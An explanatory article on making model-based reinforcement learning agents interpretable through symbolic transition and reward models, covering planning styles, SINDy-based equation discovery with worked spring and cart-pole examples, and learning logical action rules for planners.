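# Explaining Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic, Readable Models of Environments and Preferences

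## What is a model-based agent, and what would it take to explain one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from experience which actions bring it the most reward over time. Researchers have applied it to board games, robots and simulated aircraft. A model-based agent also learns how its environment works. It predicts the outcomes of its actions with a transition model, which takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and scores those outcomes with a reward function. When nobody can write down a good reward function, developers can learn one, called a preference model, from people's choices or ratings.

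Both parts are usually neural networks, and a person cannot understand a large neural network by reading its weights. Some researchers therefore replace one or both parts with symbolic models: equations, logical rules, program code, named concepts or decision trees. They want people who must trust, check or repair an agent to see what it predicts and what it pursues. How much of a decision a symbolic model can explain depends on which part of the agent it replaces.

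### A drone that follows a target

Researchers usually describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process, which has five components. A drone that must stay 20 metres from a moving target without sinking below an altitude of 50 metres can illustrate them.

- The state is a pair of numbers, the distance *d* to the target and the altitude *h*.
- The actions, one per second, are descend, fly level and climb.
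- The transition function gives the next state. Descending closes the gap by 6 metres and costs 5 metres of altitude. Level flight closes it by 3 metres. Climbing gains 5 metres and leaves the gap unchanged. With wind, or a target that turns at random, the function would give probabilities over next states.
- The reward for each step is $r = -|d - 20| - 100\,[h < 50]$, where the square bracket equals 1 if the drone is below 50 metres and 0 otherwise.
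- The discount factor, here 0.9, shrinks later rewards. The return of a plan is $r_1 + 0.9\,r_2 + 0.81\,r_3 + \dots$

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) also covers the harder case in which the agent sees only part of the state and must infer the rest from past observations.

Suppose the drone is 32 metres from the target, at an altitude of 56 metres, and plans two steps ahead. It has nine possible plans. Descending twice brings it to exactly 20 metres from the target but lowers its altitude to 46 metres, and the penalty reduces the return to −96. Descending once and then flying level gives rewards of −6 and −3, for a return of −8.7, the best of the nine. Flying level twice gives a return of −14.4.

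Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) simulate a fuller version of this task in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, where one fast jet chases another for 20 steps of about a second each. The state holds the positions, attitudes, velocities and accelerations of both aircraft, and the actions are demands for pitch, roll, yaw and thrust. The written-out reward has four terms: distance from the ideal gap of 20, error in the line of sight, roll, and a penalty of 100 for dropping below an altitude of 50. A landing task needed fifteen terms, and they spent several hours on the rewards for their three tasks before the behaviour looked reasonable. They cite this difficulty as a reason to learn rewards from people instead.

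### Learning with and without a model

A model-free agent learns to act without building an explicit transition model. Q-learning, a common example, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return that follows if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and acts well afterwards. After each step it moves the estimate towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the latest reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the drone's flight ended after two steps, the estimate for descending would settle at −8.7. That number is enough to choose an action, but it combines the forecast of 51 metres with the threshold of 50, and nobody can recover either from it.

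A model-based agent alternates between learning and planning (Alver and Precup, 2022, *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*). It fits a model to its experience and then uses the model to simulate more, which can greatly reduce the real experience it needs. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) replaced a model-free agent with a model-based one named PETS and cut the number of training steps by several orders of magnitude. They also give a reason for the model-based design that matters more for explanation, which is that it "disentangles the predictive and normative aspects" of a decision. If people's preferences change while the physics stays the same, only the reward model has to change.

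The popular term "world model" blurs this distinction. According to *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), in reinforcement learning it often means a learned transition function together with a reward predictor. Elsewhere in AI, they report, it now extends to general-purpose simulators, and there is some dispute over whether video generators qualify.

Not every learned model predicts something a person could look at. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that mastered Go and chess without access to the rules, simulates the future in vectors of internal numbers, which it trains to predict rewards, values and good moves. Dreamer, a family of agents that learn from imagined experience, adds a decoder that turns the internal state back into a predicted observation. The decoder lets a person see what the agent expects next, but not why. Murphy notes a theoretical result that any agent, even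 a model-free one, must implicitly learn a world model if it can learn to reach every multi-step goal. Someone would still have to extract that model from the weights to make it readable.

### Planning at the moment of choice, or training in advance

In decision-time planning, the agent consults its model whenever it has to act. From the current state $s_0$, the planner looks for the sequence of *H* actions that maximises

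$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(s_h, a_h, s_{h+1})\right],$$

where the transition model supplies each next state. The agent carries out the first action, observes what happens and plans again. PETS works this way, and *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists MuZero and an earlier system, PlaNet, as notable examples.

Nine plans are easy to compare, but three actions over 20 steps make about 3.5 billion plans, so practical planners evaluate only a sample. PETS uses the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of action sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted return, draws the next batch from around them, and repeats. MuZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and mostly explores the promising branches. When a branch stops before the end of the episode, a learned value function estimates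 the remaining return.

Alternatively, an agent can use its model to generate extra training experience, which researchers call background planning. Dyna, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, updates both its action values and its model after each real step. It then picks states and actions it has met before, uses the model to generate the outcomes, and updates the values again as if those steps had really happened. Dreamer similarly trains a neural policy on trajectories generated by its model. To act, the agent then only has to use its policy or value function, which is much faster than a search.

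Alver and Precup compared the two styles and found that background planning did better in the classical, table-based versions, while modern decision-time planners matched or beat modern background planners. Another advantage of decision-time planning, according to Murphy, is that developers can train the transition model on data without rewards and then use it with any reward function.

The choice also affects how faithful an explanation can be, meaning how closely it matches what produced the decision. If a planner chose the descent because a rollout ended at 51 metres, that rollout is part of the cause of the decision. A Dyna-style agent does not run such a rollout when it acts. An engineer can run its transition model afterwards and display the result, but the policy may no longer choose the action that planning with the model would select. Even a perfectly readable transition model therefore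 explains less about a Dyna-style agent than about a planner.

### Expectations, aims and search

Suppose the drone descends twice and ends up at 46 metres. The transition model could be at fault. If it predicts that each descent lowers the drone by only 1 metre, the forecast never falls below 50 metres and the dive scores well. The reward function could also be at fault. If training set the threshold at 40 metres, the agent forecasts 46 correctly but applies no penalty. The flight looks the same in both cases, but correcting the transition model requires more flight data, while correcting the reward function requires going back to the people whose preferences it should reflect.

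The search can also fail. Even if both models are correct, a planner that samples only a few of the nine plans may miss the best one and choose level flight instead. The drone then trails behind its target for a reason that appears in neither model.

In a model-based agent, an engineer can test these possibilities separately by comparing the predicted altitude with the measured one, evaluating the reward at 46 metres, or running the search for longer. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) cites a related classification from the older field of explaining automated planners, which separates explanations of the planning algorithm, the problem model and the plan. A planning problem includes both the effects of actions and the goal, so the drone's two faults would both fall under "problem model".

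Making one component of an agent readable doesn't make the others readable. In the 2022 agent of Bewley and colleagues, the reward model is a decision tree learned from preferences, small enough to print on a page, but the transition model is an ensemble of neural networks. In the jet chase task, the tree gives low reward to flight below 50, close to what the task's designers intended, yet the agent still broke the altitude limit in eight of 500 flights. We can see from the tree that indifference to altitude was not the cause, but not whether the networks failed to forecast the descent, the search missed a better manoeuvre, or other terms in the reward outweighed the danger.

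In the reverse arrangement, the transition model is readable but the reward model is a neural network. Anyone could use an exact equation for altitude to verify the forecast of 46 metres, but they couldn't tell from the reward model why the agent rated 46 metres acceptable. Few projects have tried to make both models readable. Among the 20 works that Saulières groups as readable representations of the decision problem, 14 concern the reward function alone and four concern the transition function. One of those four, from 2006, uses trees to represent both functions.

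With readable models of both the environment and preferences, a person still could not replay the billions of candidate plans, but could take any two and see why one ranks above the other. This comparison is the basis of contrastive explanation ("why this action and not that one?"). The reason for the ranking would no longer be clear if the planner relied on a neural value function for rewards beyond its horizon.

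### Readable models and post-hoc explanations

A readable model is one that a person can follow directly to work out its output. Much of the literature calls such models "intrinsically interpretable". A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training, which leaves the original model unchanged. A saliency map, for example, colours the parts of an image that most affected a network's choice. A surrogate model is a simpler model, often a decision tree, that imitates an opaque one.

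The same tree can be a readable model or a post-hoc explanation, depending on whether it controls the drone. If engineers distil a neural network into a tree and give the tree control, the drone acts on whatever the tree contains. If the network keeps control, the tree only explains the network, and it misleads wherever the two disagree. Making a component readable by design removes that risk for that component, but may make it less accurate.

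### Measuring readability

Most researchers judge readability by counting the terms in an equation, the rules in a rule set, or the leaves or nodes in a tree. Counts are easy to compute and allow comparison within one type of model, but they are a poor guide across types. A tree with 200 leaves may need only eight tests to reach an answer. Leaf counts also don't reflect what each test involves. A test on a weighted sum of many measurements is much harder to grasp than "Altitude below 50?", so Bewley and colleagues avoided trees that use such sums.

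A more direct criterion is simulatability, which the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton divided into the ability to work through a model's calculation for a single input and the ability to read the whole model. A person can sometimes trace one input through a deep decision tree without being able to read the whole tree, and a compact neural network may even be easier to read in full.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, estimated both abilities without human subjects. They used the time a computer takes to produce one action as a proxy for the effort of working through a calculation, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They trained roughly 40,000 policies and, before measuring them, had to rewrite them in a common format, plain Python with every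 operation written out in sequence. Without this step, fast array operations hid the differences between policies of the same type, so policies of very different sizes scored almost the same, contrary to what user studies had found. This concern also applies to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which used running speed as a sign of readability while its neural networks ran in PyTorch, a library with optimised array operations.

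Even a well-controlled timing test measures calculation rather than understanding. One of the rewritten policies, for a car that must climb a hill, compares three weighted sums of position and velocity and picks the largest. Anyone could reproduce its choices with a pencil without understanding why velocity has a weight of −30.83 in one of the sums. Size and speed also don't measure whether the symbols mean anything. A three-term equation over unnamed internal variables is short but tells a reader nothing. Transition models add another difficulty, because a person who can predict one step by hand may lose track long before the twentieth.

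Asking people avoids some of these problems. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, 19 machine learning practitioners rated policies for the video game Pong and gave the paper's program-like policies the highest ratings for interpretability. But these are experts' opinions about one game, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether they could predict the agent's behaviour. Saulières counted user studies in only 55 of 238 papers in the field.

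### The forms a symbolic model can take

The drone's world and its task look different in each of the main forms.

| Form | An example for the drone | Usual measure of size |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | Next altitude = altitude + climb rate × time step | Terms and operators |
| Logical rules | If the altitude is under 55 and the action is descend, the drone will be too low | Rules and conditions |
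| Program code | A function that moves the drone, checks for collisions and returns the new state | Lines or bytes |
| Decision tree | Is the altitude below 50? If so, the reward is −100; if not, test the distance | Leaves or depth |
| Named concepts | "Target in view" and "below safe altitude", each true or false | Number of concepts |

Equations suit smooth physical motion, and rules suit objects and the relations between them. Code can combine the two. Trees handle thresholds well, so they suit preferences such as a minimum altitude. Concepts usually serve as the vocabulary for one of the other forms. For tasks whose steps must happen in order, such as finding the target before following it, several researchers have written the reward as a finite-state machine, a diagram of stages with conditions for moving between them.

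Only a minority of research in explainable reinforcement learning concerns readable models of the environment or of preferences. In a survey of papers up to 2024, Saulières sorts the field by what each method explains and finds 176 works on an agent's whole policy, 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences of actions. Within the policy group, 88 works make the policy itself readable or imitate it with something that is, and trees are the most common form. Another 49 make the decision problem's states, actions, transitions or rewards readable. Of these, 33 do so by design, though many of their creators wanted better learning or generalisation, and readability was a by-product. The other 16 work only on the states, by grouping them or translating them into clearer features.

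## Can the laws of a physical system be learned as short equations?

When an agent's environment is a physical system, a few equations from mechanics could serve as the transition model. Engineers cannot always write these equations, because they may not know which forces matter or how strong they are, so researchers have tried to recover them from recorded motion. Ordinary regression can estimate the unknown constants in an equation whose form is already known, while symbolic regression must find the form as well.

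### Evolving an equation

Most symbolic regression programs imitate evolution. They store each equation as a tree, with operations such as +, × and sin at the branching points and variables or numbers at the tips. The program starts with random trees, scores each one by its error on the data, and keeps the better ones. It makes new candidates by changing part of a tree, for example replacing $x$ with $\sin x$, or by swapping branches between two trees. After many generations, it returns the most accurate equation at each level of complexity, and the user decides how much complexity to accept for greater accuracy. PySR, a widely used open-source program of this kind, also simplifies the equations it keeps and tunes their constants.

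Such a search can find any formula that its operations can express, including one that nobody had thought of, but it is slow and may miss the best formula. Basiri and Nicholson (2026), in *AutoSINDY*, point out two further weaknesses that matter for transition models. The programs usually fit each variable separately, so they struggle to capture structure that several variables share. An equation that fits the data well can also be unstable, so that the values in a simulation based on it grow without limit.

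### Choosing terms from a list

Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics, or SINDy, in 2016. Instead of searching open-endedly, the algorithm restricts itself to a library of candidate terms that the user supplies, such as $x$, $x^2$ and $\sin x$, and looks for a weighted sum of a few of them. The method relies on the observation that the equations of most physical systems have few terms.

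The algorithm solves a regression problem:

$$Y = \Theta(X)\,\Xi$$

Each row of $X$ holds the state and action at one moment. The matching row of $Y$ holds what the equation should predict, either the rate of change of the state or the state one step later. Each column of $\Theta(X)$ holds the value of one library term at every moment, and $\Xi$ holds the unknown coefficients. A term such as $x^2$ is nonlinear, but its coefficient only multiplies it, so least squares can find all the coefficients quickly.

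Least squares alone would give almost every term a small coefficient, because each term can fit a little of the measurement noise. SINDy therefore deletes every term whose coefficient is smaller than a chosen threshold, refits the rest, and repeats until no coefficient is below the threshold.

### A damped spring pushed by a force

Suppose a half-kilogram weight hangs on a spring with some friction, and a motor can push it. Its true acceleration is $a = -4x - 0.5v + 2u$, where $x$ is the displacement from rest, $v$ the velocity and $u$ the motor's force. An engineer who doesn't know this equation measures the acceleration, with small errors, at all 16 combinations of four displacements (−2, −1, 1 and 2 metres), two velocities (−1 and 1 metre per second) and two forces (−1 and 1 newton). The engineer chooses a library of seven terms and a threshold of 0.1.

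| Term | First fit | After the threshold | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.04 | dropped | |
| $x$ | −3.86 | kept | −4.03 |
| $v$ | −0.48 | kept | −0.48 |
| $u$ | 2.01 | kept | 2.01 |
| $x^2$ | −0.02 | dropped | |
| $xv$ | 0.03 | dropped | |
| $x^3$ | −0.05 | dropped | |

The first fit splits the spring's pull between $x$ and $x^3$ because the two terms rise and fall together. Once the algorithm drops $x^3$, the refit moves that term's share to $x$, whose coefficient changes from −3.86 to −4.03. The remaining coefficients are all larger than 0.1 in magnitude, so the procedure stops at $a = -4.03x - 0.48v + 2.01u$.

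The engineer can now read physical properties off the equation. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so the coefficient of 2.01 on the force implies a mass of about 0.5 kilograms, and the spring's stiffness is then about 2 newtons per metre. With a time step of 0.1 seconds, the equation also becomes a transition model in which the next velocity is $0.952v - 0.403x + 0.201u$ and the next displacement is $x + 0.1v$.

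The result depends on the engineer's choices as well as on the data. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed the friction term. Recording the velocity in millimetres per second would also have removed it, because this shrinks its coefficient to −0.00048 without changing the physics. If the library had not contained $v$, the method could not have found the friction term, however much data it had.

### Training an agent inside the equations

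*SINDy-RL for interpretable and efficient model-based reinforcement learning* (Zolman, Lagemann and colleagues, 2025) uses fitted equations as the transition model of a Dyna-style agent, which trains its policy on experience simulated with that model. One task is the cart-pole swing-up, in which the agent pushes a cart along a rail to swing a hanging pole upright and then balance it. An earlier version of the paper, *SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024), lists the settings for this task.

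1. The agent takes 8,000 random steps in the original simulator, or 80 seconds of motion.
2. The algorithm fits an ensemble of 20 SINDy models. Each model gets a random resample of the data and a library with some terms left out. For every coefficient, the final equation uses the median across the ensemble, which limits the influence of odd fits.
3. PPO, a popular model-free algorithm, trains a small neural policy entirely inside the fitted equations. It makes 40 updates, each based on 4,000 imagined steps.
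4. The policy controls the cart in the original simulator for 1,000 steps.
5. The algorithm adds these steps to its data, refits the equations and returns to step 3.

Refitting was essential. Random pushes never bring the pole near upright, so the first equations put the balance point slightly in the wrong place. An agent trained only on those equations would steer the pole to the wrong angle and never stabilise it.

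The agent also needs a reward for each imagined step. In the swing-up task, the designers' formula uses only quantities that the agent observes. In the other tasks it doesn't, so SINDy-RL fits another sparse equation that predicts the reward from the observations and actions. One of these tasks involves a swimming robot with three jointed segments, which earns reward for the forward speed of its body, although none of its sensors reports that speed. The fitted reward was

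$$\hat r = 0.917\,v_x - 0.086\,\theta_1^2 + 0.141\,v_x^2,$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed of the front segment and $\theta_1$ is the robot's orientation. A reader can see at once that the agent trains for speed at the front of the robot, as a stand-in for the speed of the whole body. This equation approximates a quantity that the simulator measures. It does not represent anyone's preferences.

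After training, the policy is still a neural network. To make a symbolic copy, Zolman and colleagues run the network on states from imagined trajectories, record its average action in each, and fit a polynomial to the results. In Pinball, a task with three cylinders in a flowing fluid, the polynomial had 66 coefficients and the network had over 5,000 parameters. The polynomial received more reward than the network in long tests.

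The copies are much smaller than the networks but not necessarily easy to understand. For the swing-up, the polynomial could have up to 55 terms, and the 2024 version reports that the fitted policies "did not end up being sparse". Smooth polynomials also cannot reproduce sudden switches. In a task where the agent rotates a cylinder to reduce its drag, the network learned to switch abruptly between full rotation in each direction. The network cut the drag by 8.7%, while its polynomial copy cut it by only 3.7%.

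The ensemble also provides an estimate of uncertainty. If the 20 models agree on a coefficient, its variance is small. For a state $x$, the total variance of the prediction is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Theta(x)\,\mathrm{Cov}(\xi_i)\,\Theta(x)^T,$$

where $\xi_i$ holds the coefficients for the $i$-th predicted variable and the covariance comes from the ensemble. In the spring example, if the models' estimates of the coefficient of $x$ had a standard deviation of 0.05, that coefficient alone would make the acceleration uncertain by 0.1 at a displacement of 2 metres and by 0.5 at 10 metres. In the swing-up, only a narrow band of states had low variance at the start of training. By the end, the trained agent moved mostly through states where the variance was low.

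Zolman and colleagues used this estimate only to inspect their models, though they suggest it could guide exploration or discourage risky actions. The estimate can miss errors because all 20 models draw on the same library. If the library lacks a necessary term, the models can agree closely and all be wrong.

### Results on carts, swimmers and fluids

For the swing-up, Zolman and colleagues trained 20 agents with each method from different random seeds. SINDy-RL with a library of second-degree terms needed about 100 times fewer steps in the original simulator than PPO alone. A library of linear terms failed because a linear model cannot represent both of the pole's resting positions, hanging and upright.

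Two agents with neural transition models also failed to learn the task with this amount of data. The researchers suspect that these models would have worked with far more. They ran one of the agents, an existing algorithm called MB-MPO, with settings its developers had chosen for a different task, so better tuning might have helped too. The experiment is good evidence that short equations need less data than neural networks on this task, but it doesn't show that neural networks cannot learn the cart-pole's motion.

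For the swimmer, the researchers trained populations of 20 policies and regularly replaced the weakest with altered copies of the strongest. The best SINDy-RL policy performed almost 30% better than the best PPO policy and used one-fiftieth as many steps in the original simulator.

Results on the rotating cylinder were less consistent. The agent observes only the lift force and its rate of change. After 13,000 steps in the original simulator, the better half of the 20 SINDy-RL agents had outperformed the best PPO agent, and some cut the drag by 11%. The worst quarter performed poorly. The researchers attribute this to early equations that diverged and gave misleading rewards, combined with unlucky starting weights in the policy network. They suggest training many agents and discarding the failures, which is practical when imagined steps take little compute. Anyone who trains only one agent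 runs a considerable risk of getting a bad one.

The savings matter most when the original simulator is slow. In the largest task, an aircraft wing uses three jets of air to counter a gust. One simulated step took about 45 seconds on four graphics processors, while the fitted equations took one to four milliseconds on an ordinary processor. SINDy-RL matched PPO's final performance after 14 hours of training, compared with 185 for PPO, but the simulator required so much computation that this comparison was limited to four seeds.

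### The cart-pole equations are not the law

According to Zolman and colleagues, none of their five tasks has dynamics that a polynomial can represent exactly. The cart-pole shows the consequences most clearly, because its true equations are in every mechanics textbook. For a cart of mass $M$ and a pole whose mass $m$ sits at distance $\ell$ from the pivot, a force $u$ produces the acceleration

$$\ddot x = \frac{u + m \sin\theta\,(\ell\,\dot\theta^2 - g\cos\theta)}{M + m\sin^2\theta},$$

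where $\theta$ is the pole's angle from upright and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The denominator changes with the angle. SINDy can only add terms together, so it cannot write this fraction with the library that the researchers used. A variant called SINDy-PI can handle fractions, but they chose not to use it and tested whether an imperfect model would be good enough.

It was good enough to swing the pole up and balance it. The 2024 version prints five learned equations, one for each observed variable. Three of them just update the cart's position and the sine and cosine of the pole's angle from the current velocities, as they should. The physics is in the other two, which give the velocity of the cart and the rotation speed of the pole one hundredth of a second later:

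$$\dot x_{k+1} = 0.998\,\dot x_k + 0.063\,u_k + 0.032\cos^2\theta_k\,u_k + 0.030\sin^2\theta_k\,u_k$$

$$\dot\theta_{k+1} = \dot\theta_k + 0.148\sin\theta_k - 0.142\cos\theta_k\,u_k + 0.005\,x_k u_k - 0.007\,x_k^2 u_k + 0.004\,x_k\cos\theta_k\,u_k$$

Since $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$, the last three terms of the velocity equation add up to roughly $0.094\,u$ at any angle, so the swinging pole has no effect on the cart in this model. A real pole pulls the cart along with it, which the textbook equation expresses through $\dot\theta^2$ and $g\cos\theta$. The library excluded the term with $\dot\theta^2\sin\theta$ because it is of third degree. It did include $\sin\theta\cos\theta$, but the fit left that term out, perhaps because a light pole has too small an effect to pass the threshold.

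In the rotation equation, the terms $0.148\sin\theta$ and $-0.142\cos\theta\,u$ have the correct form for gravity and the push of the cart. The three terms containing $x$ have no physical basis, because a push turns the pole the same way anywhere on a uniform rail. They have little effect near the middle of the rail, but at $x = 5$, where the algorithm resets the model during training, the coefficient $-0.007x^2$ reaches −0.175, which is larger than the real effect of the push.

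A reader can therefore use these equations as an exact record of the world the policy trained in. The reader can find errors in them that would be very hard to find in a neural network, and can get ideas about where to test the agent, for instance far from the middle of the rail. But the equations are not a reliable guide to the mass of the cart or to motions unlike those in the data. Since the agent is Dyna-style, they explain what shaped its policy, but not why the agent pushes left at a given moment.

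An equation can predict accurately and still have the wrong terms. Basiri and Nicholson tested their method on an oscillator whose friction varies with the cosine of its position. The cosine barely changes over the small swings in the training data, so ordinary friction fits almost as well. In 118 of 160 runs, the method returned an equation with ordinary friction. All but one of those equations passed a strict accuracy test on a new motion. Telling the two kinds of friction apart would have required data with larger swings.

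### How little data is enough?

SINDy-RL extends earlier work that used single models. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with SINDy*, Arora, da Silva and Moss (2022) found that SINDy could sometimes recover the dynamics of a simple system from one trajectory of 30 steps or fewer. Pierre-Alexandre Kamienny and Sylvain Lamprier (2022) used symbolic regression to search free-form expressions for transition models, also on simple tasks. In *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Sparse Dynamical Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise*, Maran, Tedeschi and colleagues prove bounds on the reward an agent loses while learning sparse dynamics.

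Dixit, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Less*, replaced the physics of two standard simulators with SINDy equations and trained agents in the modified simulators. They fitted the equations to 75 recorded steps for Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and 1,000 for Lunar Lander. Agents needed 35% fewer training steps for Mountain Car and 20% fewer for Lunar Lander than in the original simulators. The agents learned similar strategies, although the lander fired its main engine more often at high altitude.

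These data sets are small partly because Dixit and colleagues recorded the steps from agents that had already learned the tasks, with one action in five chosen at random. An untrained agent would not have visited the same useful states, and the step counts leave out the experience used to train the original agents. The reported correlations, nearly all above 0.99, are also less impressive than they sound, because a car moves so little in one step that predicting no movement would correlate almost perfectly with its next position.

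In their comparison of libraries, adding sines and cosines to a polynomial library reduced the mean squared error on Mountain Car from about 0.005 to 0.000003. The valley has the shape of a sine curve, so the pull of gravity along it depends on the cosine of the car's position. On Lunar Lander, polynomials alone worked best. A person who knows the valley's shape can tell that the library needs a cosine, but has no such knowledge to go on when the system is unfamiliar.

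### Noise and the choice of library

Including every plausible term in the library doesn't solve the problem, because many terms look alike over a limited range of motion and noise makes them harder to tell apart. Basiri and Nicholson showed this on six simulated systems, including a damped spring without a motor. With a library of 50 polynomial and trigonometric terms, SINDy's equations for the spring had a median of 92 operations, while the true equations need three.

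Noise does the most damage when the algorithm has to estimate rates of change, because this requires subtracting nearly equal measurements. For the spring, noise equal to 1% of the normal variation in position and velocity produced errors in the estimated rates equal to 45% of their variation. With 5% noise, the errors were more than twice as large as the signal. At 4% noise and above, SINDy's median equation for the spring did worse on a new motion than a constant guess.

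AutoSINDy builds its library of candidate terms automatically. It runs PySR on small random samples of the data and collects every equation returned, including the inaccurate ones, since a poor equation may still contain a correct term. It then splits the equations into terms and goes through them from simplest to most complex, rejecting any term that is nearly proportional to one it has already accepted. Finally, SINDy selects terms from this short library, averaging the data over short time windows in a way that avoids estimating rates of change.

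In 89.7% of 960 trials with up to 20% noise, AutoSINDy found an equation that accurately predicted the rates of change in a new motion. SINDy with the large library did so in 45.0% of trials, and PySR alone in 22.3%. Only 65.8% of AutoSINDy's equations stayed equally accurate when used to simulate two seconds of motion. The method takes about 24 seconds for systems of two or three variables, compared with less than one second for ordinary SINDy. None of the six systems includes an action, so AutoSINDy's value for training agents is still unknown.

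### Too many variables, or too few

A library also grows quickly with the number of variables. Five variables give 21 terms up to the second degree, and the 318 sensor readings in the aircraft wing task give 51,040. Zolman and colleagues therefore compressed the 318 readings into two weighted sums that captured the main patterns in the flow, and fitted equations to those sums.

Wolf, Botteghi and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Efficient Data-driven Discovery and Control of Distributed Systems*, instead compress the states and actions with autoencoders, neural networks that reduce their input to a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. SINDy then fits equations to the compressed values. This makes it possible to model much larger systems, but the equations relate unnamed quantities, and a reader needs the neural network to find out what they mean. Equations learned from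 video have the same problem.

If the observations leave out an important variable, no equation in the observed variables can be exact, however many candidate terms the library contains. In the cylinder task, for example, the agent receives the lift force but not the speed at which the cylinder is turning. SINDy also performs poorly when motion changes abruptly, as when a joint reaches its limit. In the swimmer task, the researchers avoided this by resetting the model before the joints could reach their limits.

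Resets also protect training from equations that diverge. Small errors in a polynomial model can compound over many steps until the imagined cart is moving at an impossible speed. SINDy-RL ends an imagined trajectory as soon as it leaves a fixed range, and in the swing-up it also corrects the sine and cosine after every step so that they still describe a real angle. Both measures require a person who knows which values are possible. Researchers can instead build stability or conservation of energy into the fit, but Zolman and colleagues leave that for future work, and their equations are not guaranteed to stay stable over a long rollout.

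## Can an agent learn logical rules about objects and actions?

Equations fitted to smooth motion perform poorly at abrupt changes, and in some environments almost all changes are abrupt, as when a locked door opens only once the right key is turned. To model such an environment, researchers describe each state as a list of facts about objects and look for rules that specify how each action changes the list. Planning programs have used such rules since the early 1970s, but people usually had to write them by hand. Learning the rules from observed actions is called action model learning.

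### The action rule of classical planning

A fact combines a predicate, which names a property or relation, with the objects it describes, as in locked(door3) or fits(key7, door3). The early planner STRIPS introduced the standard form of action rule, and most planners now read such rules in a common notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A rule has three parts:

- the preconditions, which are facts that must hold, or must not hold, before the action can succeed
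- the facts that the action makes true, written $\text{eff}^+$
- the facts that the action makes false, written $\text{eff}^-$

If the preconditions hold in state $s$, then the next state, in the notation of *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is

$$s' = (s - \text{eff}^-) \cup \text{eff}^+.$$

All other facts stay the same, so a rule for unlocking a door doesn't have to mention the furniture. Rules also use variables in place of particular objects, so one rule can cover every key and every door, including those the agent has never seen.

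### Learning to unlock a door

Suppose a robot has an action unlock(*k*, *d*), which tries key *k* in door *d*, but doesn't know when the action works. It makes three attempts with different keys and doors.

| Before the attempt | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot holds *k* | yes | yes | yes |
| The robot is beside *d* | yes | yes | yes |
| *k* fits *d* | yes | yes | no |
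| *d* is locked | yes | yes | yes |
| The light is on | yes | yes | yes |
| *d* is red | yes | no | yes |
| **Result** | *d* unlocked | *d* unlocked | no change |

The agent infers the action's effects by comparing the states before and after each success. Both times, unlocked(*d*) appeared in the list of facts and locked(*d*) disappeared, so the action makes the first true and the second false.

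The agent infers the preconditions by keeping only the facts that held before every success. Attempt 2 worked on a door that wasn't red, so redness cannot be necessary. The other five facts held before both successes. Any subset of them might be the true precondition, which leaves 32 possibilities.

Attempt 3 failed, and of the five remaining facts only "*k* fits *d*" was missing, so that fact must be a precondition. This cuts the possibilities to 16. If the light had also been off, the failure would have shown only that at least one of the two facts was necessary, and 24 possibilities would have remained.

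The three attempts don't show whether the light has to be on. A cautious learner treats every fact it hasn't ruled out as a requirement, so its plans will work, but the robot won't unlock doors in the dark. A bold learner requires only what a failure has proved necessary, and might plan to unlock a door from across the building. One attempt with the light off and everything else in place would show whether the light is necessary.

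This procedure assumes that the robot observes every fact correctly, that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and that there is only one set of preconditions. If the robot mistook a fitting key for the wrong one during a single successful attempt, the intersection would permanently drop a real precondition. Most later methods relax one or more of these assumptions.

### Actions with uncertain outcomes

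A robot's gripper sometimes drops what it picks up. Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling (2007), in *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains*, replaced an action's single list of effects with several possible outcomes, each with a probability. One example rule covers picking up a block *X* that sits on another block, when the gripper is empty and the stack is not too high. The gripper lifts *X* with probability 0.7, nothing changes with probability 0.1, and the remaining 0.2 is assigned to an outcome labelled "noise".

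The noise outcome covers everything too rare or messy to describe, such as the many ways a tower can collapse. It keeps the rules short, but the model gives no prediction for those cases. Planning still requires a value for them, so the researchers set this to three-quarters of the value of staying in the same state. They acknowledge that this is a guess, and that a collapse should be valued differently if the goal is to put all the blocks on the table.

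Their algorithm looks for rules that make the observed outcomes likely without becoming too long. It maximises

$$\sum \log_{10} P(s' \mid s, a) \;-\; 0.5 \times (\text{number of elementary statements in the rules}),$$

with a probability of one in ten million for any particular result that the model treats as noise. In a worked example, the gripper tries three times to put one block onto another. Twice the target already has a block on top, and the held block lands once on that upper block and once on the table. The third time the target is clear and the block lands on it. A model that calls everything noise scores 3 × −7 = −21. The search ends with two rules, one for covered targets (half the time on the upper block, half on the table) and one for clear targets. They contain eight statements, which cost 4 points, and the two even chances cost another 0.6, for a score of −4.6.

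Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so the algorithm improves its rules one change at a time and may miss the best set. It can also define new predicates from old ones. Starting with little more than which block rests on which, it defined "clear", "in the gripper", "top of the stack" and "height". Using these predicates, it learned, for example, that trying to pick up a small block with another on top of it usually lifts the upper one.

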